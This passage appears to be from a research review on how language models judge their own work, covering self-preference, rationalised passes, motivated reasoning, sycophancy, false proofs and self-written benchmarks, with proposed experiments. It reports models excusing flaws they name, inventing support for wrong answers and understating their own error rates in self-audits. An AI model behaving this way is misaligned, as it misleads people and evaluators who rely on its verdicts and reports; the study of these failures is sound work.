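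Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. A difference of 0.5 points is 5% of Khullar's scale. The August study's 0.43 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and its 0.20 points on research proposals is about 2% of the distance from 1 to 10. An effect as small as the one on proposals could easily fit within the variation that Khullar and colleagues considered minor. The August study could detect this effect because it had thousands of ratings and compared the same items under both labels.

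The tasks also differed. Khullar and colleagues ran their label check on ratings of how risky a patch was, not how correct it was. Risk in code is partly a matter of fact, but there is no right answer to whether a set of story elements is original. That probably leaves more room for a label to influence the score. The smaller effect on research proposals is consistent with this, although the rating scale and the style of the items also changed. The graders in the August study were also newer, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while those in Khullar's study were from 2025 or earlier.

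The results for false attribution are harder to reconcile. In the August study, graders responded to a false label as much as to a true one. In Khullar's code experiment, putting another model's patch in the grader's turn had little effect. The results differ possibly because a list of someone else's sentences contains almost nothing to contradict a false label, while a patch contains many small choices that the grader wouldn't have made. Testing this would require showing the same patches, in both user and assistant turns and with true and false labels, to graders that had and hadn't written them.

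The answer affects how far to trust a test with planted failures. If models judge research proposals as they judge code, a model may reject flawed proposals that the researcher wrote, even when they appear in its own turn, and still pass equally flawed proposals of its own. The measured true negative rate (TNR) would then be too high. A safer test would use flawed proposals that the model wrote and experts have already rejected, left in the turn where the model wrote them.

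## Does the model miss the flaw or excuse it?

A model that passes a proposal with no comparison group may not detect that the design needs one, or it may detect the flaw, perhaps even write it down, and pass the proposal anyway. Both failures produce the report "all 20 qualify", but they call for different remedies. The first requires help from something that can detect the flaw, while changing the question may be enough to fix the second.

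Either failure is plausible. If the model left out the comparison group because it didn't know one was needed, it could also fail to notice the omission. But GPT-5 was better at telling its good patches from its bad ones in a new conversation, so it wasn't fully using that ability in the original one.

### When a model's own verdicts help

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's work improves when you keep only what the model approves. They call this the generation-verification gap. For a simple filter,

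gap = (share of kept candidates that are good) − (share of all candidates that are good).

In the earlier terms, this gap is *g* × TPR ÷ pass rate − *g*, which is positive whenever TPR + TNR is greater than 1. In the paper's illustration, a model answers a question about babysitting wages five times and gets it right three times (60%). It then approves three of the five answers, two of which are right (67%), so the gap is about 7 percentage points. In the worked example with 20 proposals, the gap is 6 points (from 40% to 46%). If the model passes every answer, the gap is zero, whether it missed the flaws or excused them.

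The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that hadn't yet had chat training, and each model graded its own answers. On school maths problems, filtering the answers by these grades didn't help the smallest models, but larger ones usually gained a few points. On trivia questions, no model gained as much as 1 point. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering by its own grades added almost nothing. We'd expect this if a fact is either stored in the model or not, because checking an answer draws on the same memory as producing it.

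Anyone can check a completed small Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, yet only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, gained from filtering. Qwen-2 72B went from 9% correct to 26%. A weak grader may therefore be unable to detect a flaw that a person can easily check for.

The benefit of checking also depends on whose work the model checks. When Qwen-2 72B scored maths answers by a tiny model from the same family, filtering by those scores raised accuracy by 21.6 points, compared with 2.3 points when it scored its own. Part of the difference arises because a strong model has fewer wrong answers to discard, but Song and colleagues also think its remaining errors are harder to detect.

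The models most often gave their own answers 10 out of 10. The scores still carried some information, and the gap generally grew as the researchers raised the pass mark. A model can therefore be far too generous and still rank its good work slightly above its bad work.

An earlier paper had less encouraging results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models from the Llama, GPT and other families write several answers to a question and then choose the best. In 54 of 56 comparisons, covering maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, the model's choice wasn't significantly better than an answer picked at random.

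The two papers disagree less than this suggests. On the same set of maths problems, Llama-2 70B's score rose from 44.0% to 46.2% when it chose among its own answers, which Jiang and colleagues did not consider a reliable improvement. Song and colleagues found gains of 3.4 and 4.9 points for the same model, depending on how it graded. Both results are consistent with a small real benefit that Jiang and colleagues had too few answers to detect. But these models are old, and most answered without the long reasoning that current models use.

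### Mistakes that a model can catch elsewhere

If a model can identify its own error when asked separately, it has the knowledge to see it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. Both models almost always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained. When the first word was wrong, the explanation gave false support for it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorisation.

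The researchers then asked, in a new session, about the invented claim alone, such as whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their first word. The models made far fewer errors when asked to reason step by step before answering, but they still supported most of the remaining wrong answers with claims they could refute separately.

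This is good evidence that the models could have recognized their mistakes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new session, because the follow-up question was also much narrower than the original and pointed the model to the mistake. The researchers also asked only about false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have seemed very good at spotting errors.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made a cleaner comparison by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to flawed steps in long maths solutions. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

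1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own turn) ÷ (share corrected in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's messages but only 28 of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%. Across 14 open models that didn't use extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui attributes this to training. Most datasets of example conversations used to train ordinary chat models contain almost no cases of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Reasoning models learn from text full of such corrections, and their blind spot was small or even negative. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the ordinary models' blind spot by 89%, which would be hard to explain if they couldn't produce the right answer.

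However, in Tsui's two conditions, a user who writes "the answer is 3" invites a reply, but nothing prompts the model to check an error in its own turn. The blind spot therefore measures how rarely models correct themselves without being asked. A researcher who says "keep only the rigorous ones" is asking the model to check its outputs, so the blind spot could be much smaller when models filter their own work.

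The injected errors also weren't the models' own. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3–10.8%. This is a lower bound on what they could have caught, since a better question might have revealed more. But it is far below the 67% and 87% in the earlier study, probably because those models only had to check one simple claim. Asking what the treatment group is compared with is a similarly simple check. It is harder to judge whether parents who accept tutoring also help more with homework, and a model that overlooked this problem when it wrote the proposal may well overlook it again.

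### Flaws that the grader writes down

Sometimes the grader's own output mentions the flaw, so we don't have to infer that the grader could detect it. Rajasekaran's grader, for example, reported bugs and then gave reasons to dismiss them. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides other cases, with known scores. It had four models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students, using the marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the answers. A second person marked 50 of the answers and never differed from the expert by that much.

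In one answer, the student made an algebra mistake near the beginning and worked with the wrong function from then on. Gemini called this a "Major Error" but reasoned that the later steps were still logical and gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. In another, Gemini noted that the student hadn't proved the general case and had summed a series incorrectly, but gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

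Mao and colleagues say that the problem in these two cases is less detecting errors than deciding how many marks to deduct for them. That seems right, so we should be careful about calling this rationalisation. A teacher who believes in giving credit for method might award similar marks without being biased towards any conclusion. These are also selected examples of a model grading students, so they don't show how often models excuse flaws in their own work.

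A grader that misses a flaw outright leaves it out of its feedback. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers that other models had written for a Polish legal exam. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it largely overlooked the weaknesses that the human examiners listed. It placed the best and worst answers only 5 points apart, while the examiners put 29 points between GPT-4.1 and the weakest model. Feedback that mentions a flaw shows that the grader found it, but GPT-4o's omissions don't prove that it was unable to see the weaknesses, because it may never have looked for them.

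### Why a written justification is weak evidence

A grader's stated reasons may not show how it reached its verdict, because a model can write convincing reasons for a verdict it reached another way. Researchers call it motivated reasoning when a model reasons towards an answer already fixed by something other than the merits.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, measured motivated reasoning by asking three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its reasoning as motivated. The hint was an expert's opinion, a hidden label marking the "correct" choice, or an earlier assistant turn that already contained the answer. The earlier turn was the most effective hint. This setup closely resembles self-filtering, where the user asks the model to judge proposals from its own earlier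 turn. However, the models may have taken a request to explain an existing answer as a request to defend it.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Using activity from before the model started writing its reasoning, the classifier predicted motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5-nano did from reading all of the written reasoning. Using activity from the end of the reasoning, it did better than GPT-5-nano. A stronger model in GPT-5-nano's place might have narrowed the difference.

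In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small models and could usually predict the final answer from a model's internal activity before its reasoning began. They then altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite answer. One model that had correctly judged a sentence about sport to be implausible now called it plausible, and supported this with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the stated facts were true, but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

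An early answer isn't always a bad sign, since a model that already knows the answer can explain it honestly afterwards. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model already held a strong belief, its answers were mostly the same with and without reasoning. But on logic problems, Cox and colleagues found it much harder to predict the answer in advance, and reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. Judging rigour could resemble either kind of task, since a model might go by a general impression of the proposal or work through how the groups differ.

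A model can reach a correct verdict and still give the wrong reasons for it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had models choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error. On a set of difficult pairs, they checked the models' explanations for their correct choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations identified the relevant error or point of comparison 83.3% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's did so only 44.4% of the time. Someone who saw only Flash's verdicts would overestimate how often it had found the error.

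One response is to check whether the explanation supports the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes instructions for a second model to flag explanations that contradict the verdict or are too vague to justify it. This check would catch a grader that lists a fatal flaw and then passes the work, but it would miss a well-made rationalisation, because that does support the verdict.

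### Testing the 20 proposals

A better approach is to change how the researcher asks and see whether the verdicts change. The test starts from the conversation as it stood just after the model wrote the 20 proposals, before it had judged any of them. Otherwise the earlier "all 20 qualify" would still be there for the model to defend. The researcher makes three copies:

1. In the first, the model gets the usual instruction to keep only the rigorous proposals.
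2. In the second, it names the most serious flaw in each proposal before giving a verdict.
3. In the third, it does the same in a new conversation, with the list pasted in and no author named.

The first comparison (1 and 2) tests the effect of asking for flaws first, and the second (2 and 3) tests the effect of the model's earlier turn. If the usual instruction again produces a unanimous pass, these are the patterns to look for among the 12 flawed proposals:

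| Explanation | Flaws first, same conversation | Flaws first, new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't see the flaw | Doesn't name it, passes | Doesn't name it, passes |
| It settles on a pass and then defends it | Names it, rejects | Names it, rejects |
| It defends work in its own turn | Omits or excuses it, passes | Names it, rejects |
| It thinks the flaw is minor | Names it, passes | Names it, passes |

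A model that favours its own text for its style or content would stay lenient in the new conversation, so it could look like a model that can't see the flaw. Adding another author's flawed proposals, as in the test for self-preference, would help to distinguish the two.

The second pattern is also less certain than the table suggests. Cox and colleagues' results suggest that a model may settle on a verdict before it lists the flaws, in which case asking for flaws first wouldn't remove the problem. A change in the verdicts is therefore good evidence that the model could detect the flaw, but a lack of change could have several explanations.

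Asking a model to find flaws can also lead it to report flaws that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and faulty versions of more than 700 programs. The models wrongly rejected more of the correct programs when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any problems. They had to give the verdict first, so the request alone seems to have made them harsher.

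The researcher may still want to ask for reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, on its easier items, judges' scores and choices generally agreed less when the judges had to answer without explaining first. The results on harder items were mixed.

The 8 sound proposals show how often the model raises false alarms. If the model in the new conversation rejects 9 of the 12 flawed proposals but also 6 of the 8 sound ones, it has only become stricter. The researcher should also count a flaw as found only if it is the one the experts identified, since almost any study proposal has some weakness.

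Each version of the instruction also needs several runs. If every initial verdict was a pass, verdicts can only change to fail, so ordinary variation between runs would look like greater rigour. Repeating the original instruction shows how many rejections appear even when the wording stays the same.

It is also useful to ask what the treatment group is compared with in each proposal, because this factual question doesn't invite criticism. If the model answers "nothing" and still calls the design rigorous, it has the relevant fact but either doesn't apply it or doesn't think it matters. Asking whether a study without a comparison group can show that a treatment works would help to tell these two explanations apart.

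The model will most likely miss some flaws and excuse others. Current models can probably spot a missing comparison group when asked, but they are more likely to overlook an unsuitable one in every version of the test. Because a single list can contain both missed and excused flaws, the researcher should compare the answers proposal by proposal.

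## Is this sycophancy?

A model that notes that a proposal lacks a comparison group but passes it anyway may be fitting its verdict to what the researcher seems to want. That would be sycophancy under some definitions but not others.

### Agreeing with a claim or protecting a self-image

The narrowest definition of sycophancy requires the user to make a claim that the model agrees with. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement when the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. This excludes cases where the model simply doesn't know the answer. The paper treats flattery as a separate behaviour.

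*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition of sycophancy, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the image of themselves that people want to maintain around others. A model can protect a user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them. When users asked for advice, the 11 models tested validated them 72% of the time, while people did so 22% of the time.

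They also took disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the 1,591 pairs of accounts. GPT-5 did so in 22% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 15%. These disputes have no factual answer, but clearing both parties is inconsistent.

Neither definition fits the 20 proposals neatly. The researcher never claims that they are all rigorous, and "keep only the rigorous ones" suggests the opposite. Rejecting 12 of them wouldn't embarrass the researcher either, since the model wrote them. (It might if the researcher had supplied the idea behind them or had already praised them.)

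The broad definition also covers hedging and accepting a doubtful premise. If failing to criticise is enough, almost any lenient verdict counts as sycophantic, and the label no longer explains the leniency. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses an intermediate definition that includes beliefs the user only implies. If this definition is extended to implied wishes, it predicts that the verdicts will change when the researcher seems to want something different.

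Papers use these terms differently, so the definitions need checking in each one. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses "agreement sycophancy" for flattering a user's self-image. That is closer to what Cheng and colleagues mean by sycophancy than repeating an incorrect sum is.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers train most chat assistants partly on human preferences. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose one, and a preference model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people choose the agreeable reply slightly more often, the assistant can learn to agree.

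Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 pairs of replies from a set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

probability that people prefer reply A = σ(*α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + … + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃),

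where each *φ* is 1, 0 or −1 depending on which reply has more of a feature, *α* is that feature's weight, and σ is the logistic function. A weight of 0.24 would raise the chance from 50% to 56%, which is about as much as any single feature did. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful replies.

Sharma's team also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on replies to users who stated common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

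Newer work finds a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set with raters from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right, so some of the preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers. When users made invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so it depends heavily on the source of the ratings.

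Automated graders can reward agreement too. The same researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus wrote rubrics for them without any mention of sycophancy, yet the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised each value and on rubrics that emphasised its opposite. Models trained on the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and those trained on its opposite did so 36.9% of the time. The gap is small given that the values were chosen to produce one, and for 20 randomly chosen values it went in both directions.

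All these studies measured how models respond to users' claims and feelings. None tested whether raters prefer a filter that keeps 20 proposals to one that keeps 8, the preference that would most directly explain a unanimous pass.

### What a request for a list implies

If a user asks for 20 proposals and the model keeps only three when told to filter them, its first reply looks like a failure. An empty list looks like a refusal to help. Training on human ratings could therefore favour a long list even when the user has asked for a filter. When Niimi asked models for ten journal articles per topic, they filled out their lists with misdescribed and invented papers, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

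Models can also respond to very slight hints. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from 2023 for feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions. The feedback was more positive when the user said they had written the text, even though the user hadn't said what kind of feedback they wanted. The 95% figure may also be relevant, because "none of these qualify" resembles a bare correction, and a model might learn that such replies score badly unless they include a good explanation.

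But the word "only" implies that the researcher expects some proposals to fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on messages that called for some disagreement. The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it. The two groups contained different messages, so openness may not explain the whole gap. Still, a researcher who asks a model to filter a list is clearly inviting criticism.

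Self-preference also appears in pipelines where no user has said what result they want. Pombal and colleagues' graders had no sign that anyone hoped for a pass, yet GPT-5 was far more lenient towards its own failed code than towards failed code from unrelated models. A grader trying to please the user should have been lenient towards both. Roytburg and colleagues re-tested similar pipelines, including one in which experimenters swapped synonyms and paraphrased answers to disguise which model wrote them. The self-preference that remained after their controls is hard to explain as deference, because no user had stated a favourite.

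Preference training may leave models with a general habit of approval that persists when there is nobody to please. This version of the sycophancy explanation predicts the same verdicts as general leniency and differs only on where the leniency came from, so no test of the verdicts could distinguish the two.

Even in ordinary conversations, users may matter less than the word "sycophancy" implies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the user believes it. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, the models agreed with the source more often than with the user. The model's earlier turn may likewise serve as evidence that the 20 proposals are good. If so, the model would be giving its own text too much weight, and the researcher's approval would matter little.

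### False theorems and "self-sycophancy"

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove 504 false theorems. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn each one into a false but plausible statement. One original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest areas of a hexagon drawn through six given points, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the altered problems.

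A response counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw in the theorem and offered a proof. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 the highest, at 70.2%. Unlike the narrow definition, this one also counts responses from models that couldn't tell that the theorem was false.

To see how much inability mattered, the researchers took the 321 problems that had originally asked for a proof and checked whether each model could solve the true version. These are the rates at which five of the models "proved" the false version:

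| Model | True version solved | True version not solved | Difference | All proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% | 26.2 points | 38.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.4% | 43.2% | 0.8 points | 43.0% |
| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 45.6% | 4.6 points | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.9% | 13.6 points | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 27.9 points | 78.8% |

The published rates imply that GPT-5 solved about a third of the true versions. In every 100 proof problems, it would give about 7 false proofs on the 34 it could solve and 31 or 32 on the 66 it couldn't. So being unable to solve the problems probably accounts for a good part of GPT-5's rate. It explains much less for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate hardly changed. A small model graded the proofs of the true versions, probably with some errors.

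Even the 21.5% isn't clearly sycophancy. A model can solve the true problem and still miss a subtle change to it, and problems that ask for a proof are normally provable. Instructing DeepSeek-V3.1 to flag unprovable statements lowered its rate by 34.1 percentage points. It could evidently catch many of the false theorems but didn't check them without being told to. That may reflect deference to the user or a reasonable assumption that the question was sound.

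Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment *error* from judgment *bias*. A grader makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the work, and shows a bias when something irrelevant changes its verdict while the quality of the work stays the same. BrokenMath's main test counts wrong answers without varying anything irrelevant, so it can't separate the two.

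The paper's "self-sycophancy" experiment comes closer, and it resembles self-filtering. The user asks the model for an interesting theorem. The researchers replace the model's reply with one of the false theorems, so that it appears to be the model's own work, and the user then asks for a full proof. Petrov and colleagues report that false proofs became up to 15.6 percentage points more common.

However, the instructions changed as well. The standard prompt told the model to state any uncertainty clearly and described this as much better than making incorrect claims. The self-sycophancy prompt asked only for a full, carefully explained proof. Removing the instruction about uncertainty could have caused the whole increase. A fair comparison would use the same short request in both conditions and change only whether the theorem appears in the user's message or the model's turn.

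The name is also misleading. The user wants a proof in both conditions, so a real difference between them would be self-attribution bias. (*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses "self-sycophancy" for something else again, a model's tendency to follow its own stereotype of a person it is imitating.)

Another BrokenMath experiment had a model filter its own work. Qwen3-235B wrote four responses to each false theorem and then picked the best in a knockout tournament. This lowered its rate of false proofs by 8.6 points, from 65.1% to about 56.5%. The rate would have fallen much further if the model had always picked a response that pointed out that the theorem was false when there was one. But the grading prompt asked which *proof* was better and listed faults such as skipped steps, without mentioning that the theorem might be false. By that rubric, a response that refuses to prove the theorem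 looks like a poor proof. The model's choices may therefore reflect the wrong standard rather than sycophancy.

### A two-by-two test

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying who wrote the proposals and what the user seems to want. The grader would use the same rubric throughout to judge its own flawed proposals and equally flawed ones by another author. For each author's proposals, the user would say "I'm hoping to take most of these forward" in some trials and "I'm hoping to narrow this down to a few" in others.

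The three explanations predict different patterns. These are invented figures for the share of flawed proposals that the grader passes:

| Explanation | Own work, user hopes for many | Own work, user hopes for few | Another's work, user hopes for many | Another's work, user hopes for few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Self-preference | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
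| Sycophancy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Self-preference and sycophancy | 90% | 65% | 65% | 40% |

The effect of the user's wish is the average gap between "many" and "few" across the two authors. In the bottom row it is [(90 − 65) + (65 − 40)] ÷ 2 = 25 points, and the effect of authorship is also 25 points. The two effects might also interact. If the grader passed 75% of its own flawed proposals when the user hoped for many and 50% in the other three cells, it would favor its own proposals only when the user hoped for many.

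Each verdict counts towards both effects, so the design needs fairly few verdicts. About 29 flawed proposals in each cell, or 116 independent verdicts in all, would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 50% for either effect. Detecting an interaction of 25 percentage points would take about four times as many verdicts.

A user who hopes many proposals will pass can seem to be giving permission to lower the standard, and a model that lowers it is arguably following instructions. The flawed proposals should therefore have problems serious enough to fail under any sensible reading of the rubric. The lists should also include sound proposals, to show whether a model that rejects more when the user hopes few will pass is rejecting good ones just to keep the number low.

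The other author's proposals shouldn't appear to be the user's, because models respond differently to work the user claims with "I wrote". They also shouldn't carry the name of a real model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Those differences could reflect the models' reputations, regardless of which model is grading.

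A third condition, using the ordinary instruction with no stated hope, would also be useful. A model may defer to an explicit wish without inferring one from a plain request, so a large gap between "many" and "few" wouldn't prove that sycophancy caused the original unanimous pass. Sycophancy becomes a much better explanation if the plain request gives the same results as "many", and "few" leads the model to reject mainly the flawed proposals. It is a poor explanation if all 20 proposals pass even when the user hopes for few.

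### Studies that ran part of it

Several studies have varied what the user tells the model. Sharma and colleagues' feedback experiment is the most relevant, because it kept the text the same while the user claimed to like it, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. The assistants were more positive about text the user liked and more negative about text they disliked. But the experiment measured the tone of the feedback, not whether the text met a fixed standard, and a warmer tone doesn't necessarily mean that more work passes. The experiment also used very old assistants.

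*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model both sides of a dispute in full and changes only their order and the labels "me" and "them". This avoids a weakness in the Reddit test, where GPT-4o's retelling could have made the other party look better or worse. The design also suits self-filtering, since the researcher could swap the label on a proposal without changing its wording.

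*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's judgment of a post about an unspecified person with its reply when a user sends the same post. Only the first case includes an explicit request for evaluation, so the lack of one in the second could explain part of any difference, much as in Tsui's comparison of errors in user and assistant turns.

Zhou and colleagues include sycophancy among the 12 biases they test for in graders, but the flattery they study is in the replies being graded. A grader fails if it prefers a reply that agrees with the user it addresses over one that is right. The person asking for the verdict has no stake in it. To exclude errors caused by lack of knowledge, the researchers count only comparisons that the grader originally got right. This control is sensible, but it wouldn't work on a filter that passes everything, because such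 a filter has no correct rejections to use as a baseline.

The best evidence on authorship is still the work by Khullar, Pombal and others on labels, code and assistant turns. Nobody seems to have varied authorship and the user's wish in the same study. The separate results make it plausible that both matter, but they come from different tasks and mostly different models, so they can't show which matters more when a model filters its own proposals.

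## What happens when self-grades feed evaluation and training?

A researcher who reads the 20 proposals can still notice that 12 of them are flawed, whatever the model reported. But the model's verdict often goes straight to another program, which uses it to rank models, decide that a draft is finished, or choose training data. A false pass causes different harm in each case.

### When a contestant writes and grades the test

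Writing a benchmark by hand is slow, so some developers have a model write the tasks and grade the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested what happens when that model's own answers are among those it grades. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded the translations.

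The researchers converted the grades into rankings, where 1 is best. These are the average ranks:

| Model being ranked | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. The paper measures self-bias as a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) ÷ 2 = −0.55, compared with −0.26 for Gemini and −0.29 for GPT-4.1. With only three models, this measure probably exaggerates self-bias, because a model that ranks itself first pushes the others down. Some of Claude's −0.55 therefore comes from the other models favouring themselves.

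A model might also deserve its higher scores on texts it wrote, because it translates them better. To check, the researchers scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation metric that isn't based on any of the three models. The self-bias shrank but didn't disappear (−0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude). By that metric, the models were somewhat better at translating their own texts, so the test would be unfair even with a perfect grader.

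Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and from grading it compound, because a model that did both favoured itself more than one that only wrote the test. But the two biases don't simply add up. GPT-4.1's self-bias was larger in magnitude when it only graded translations of human-written texts (−0.44) than when it did both jobs (−0.29), although the two averages may cover different languages.

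The advantage a model gets from writing the test seems to come partly from poor command of the language. In Bemba and Aymara, the models relied on a few habitual patterns, and 22% of Gemini's texts were so repetitive that the researchers counted them as degenerate. A model translates its own degenerate text better than other models do. This can't be the whole explanation, since none of Claude's texts were degenerate and Claude had the largest bias overall.

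The paper describes self-bias as near zero for open-ended chat requests in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in both languages, roughly the same as in Bemba. Using English may therefore not be enough to make a self-made benchmark safe.

Several newer benchmarks checked their judges and found no such problem. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are, dropped judges from its panel one at a time, and no model lost rank when its own company's judge was removed. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful self-preference in English or Kiswahili. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, judges from three companies ranked five models in the same order. GPT-5.6-terra was the strictest judge, but it was strict with all the models, so the order didn't change.

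These results are reassuring about panels of judges, but they are weaker evidence about a single model that writes the test and grades it alone. Rankings are also insensitive to modest bias, which changes the order only when two models are close.

A judge that is more lenient toward some systems than others can rank them wrongly even without self-preference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about solar cells. One system answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B, judging without reference answers, passed 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and ranked it first. The judge must have scored the system's accuracy at 65% or higher (0.958 × 0.679), while the most accurate system got 52.6% right.

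In the same study, one judge's grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true 20.4%, even though it had rejected a third of the correct answers and passed 8.9% of the wrong ones. The two errors nearly cancelled out because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones.

### Ranking models by their self-audits

Instead of grading rivals, a model can report how often its own work fails, and a developer could use those reports to choose between models. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested this with 12 models. Each model received three facts about a user, then did something that invited guesswork, such as describing the user's apartment or writing a dating profile. In a later turn, it sorted every claim it had made about the user into one of four classes. *Grounded* claims restate a fact and *reasonable* ones go one common-sense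 step further. *Stereotype* claims rely on what people of that kind are supposedly like, and *fabricated* ones have no basis at all. The measure is

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims.

Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't a contestant, classified the same claims as an outside judge. On whether a claim was over-inference, it agreed with a human annotator for 95% of a sample of 400. These are half of the models:

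| Model | Rate by its own audit | Rate by the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

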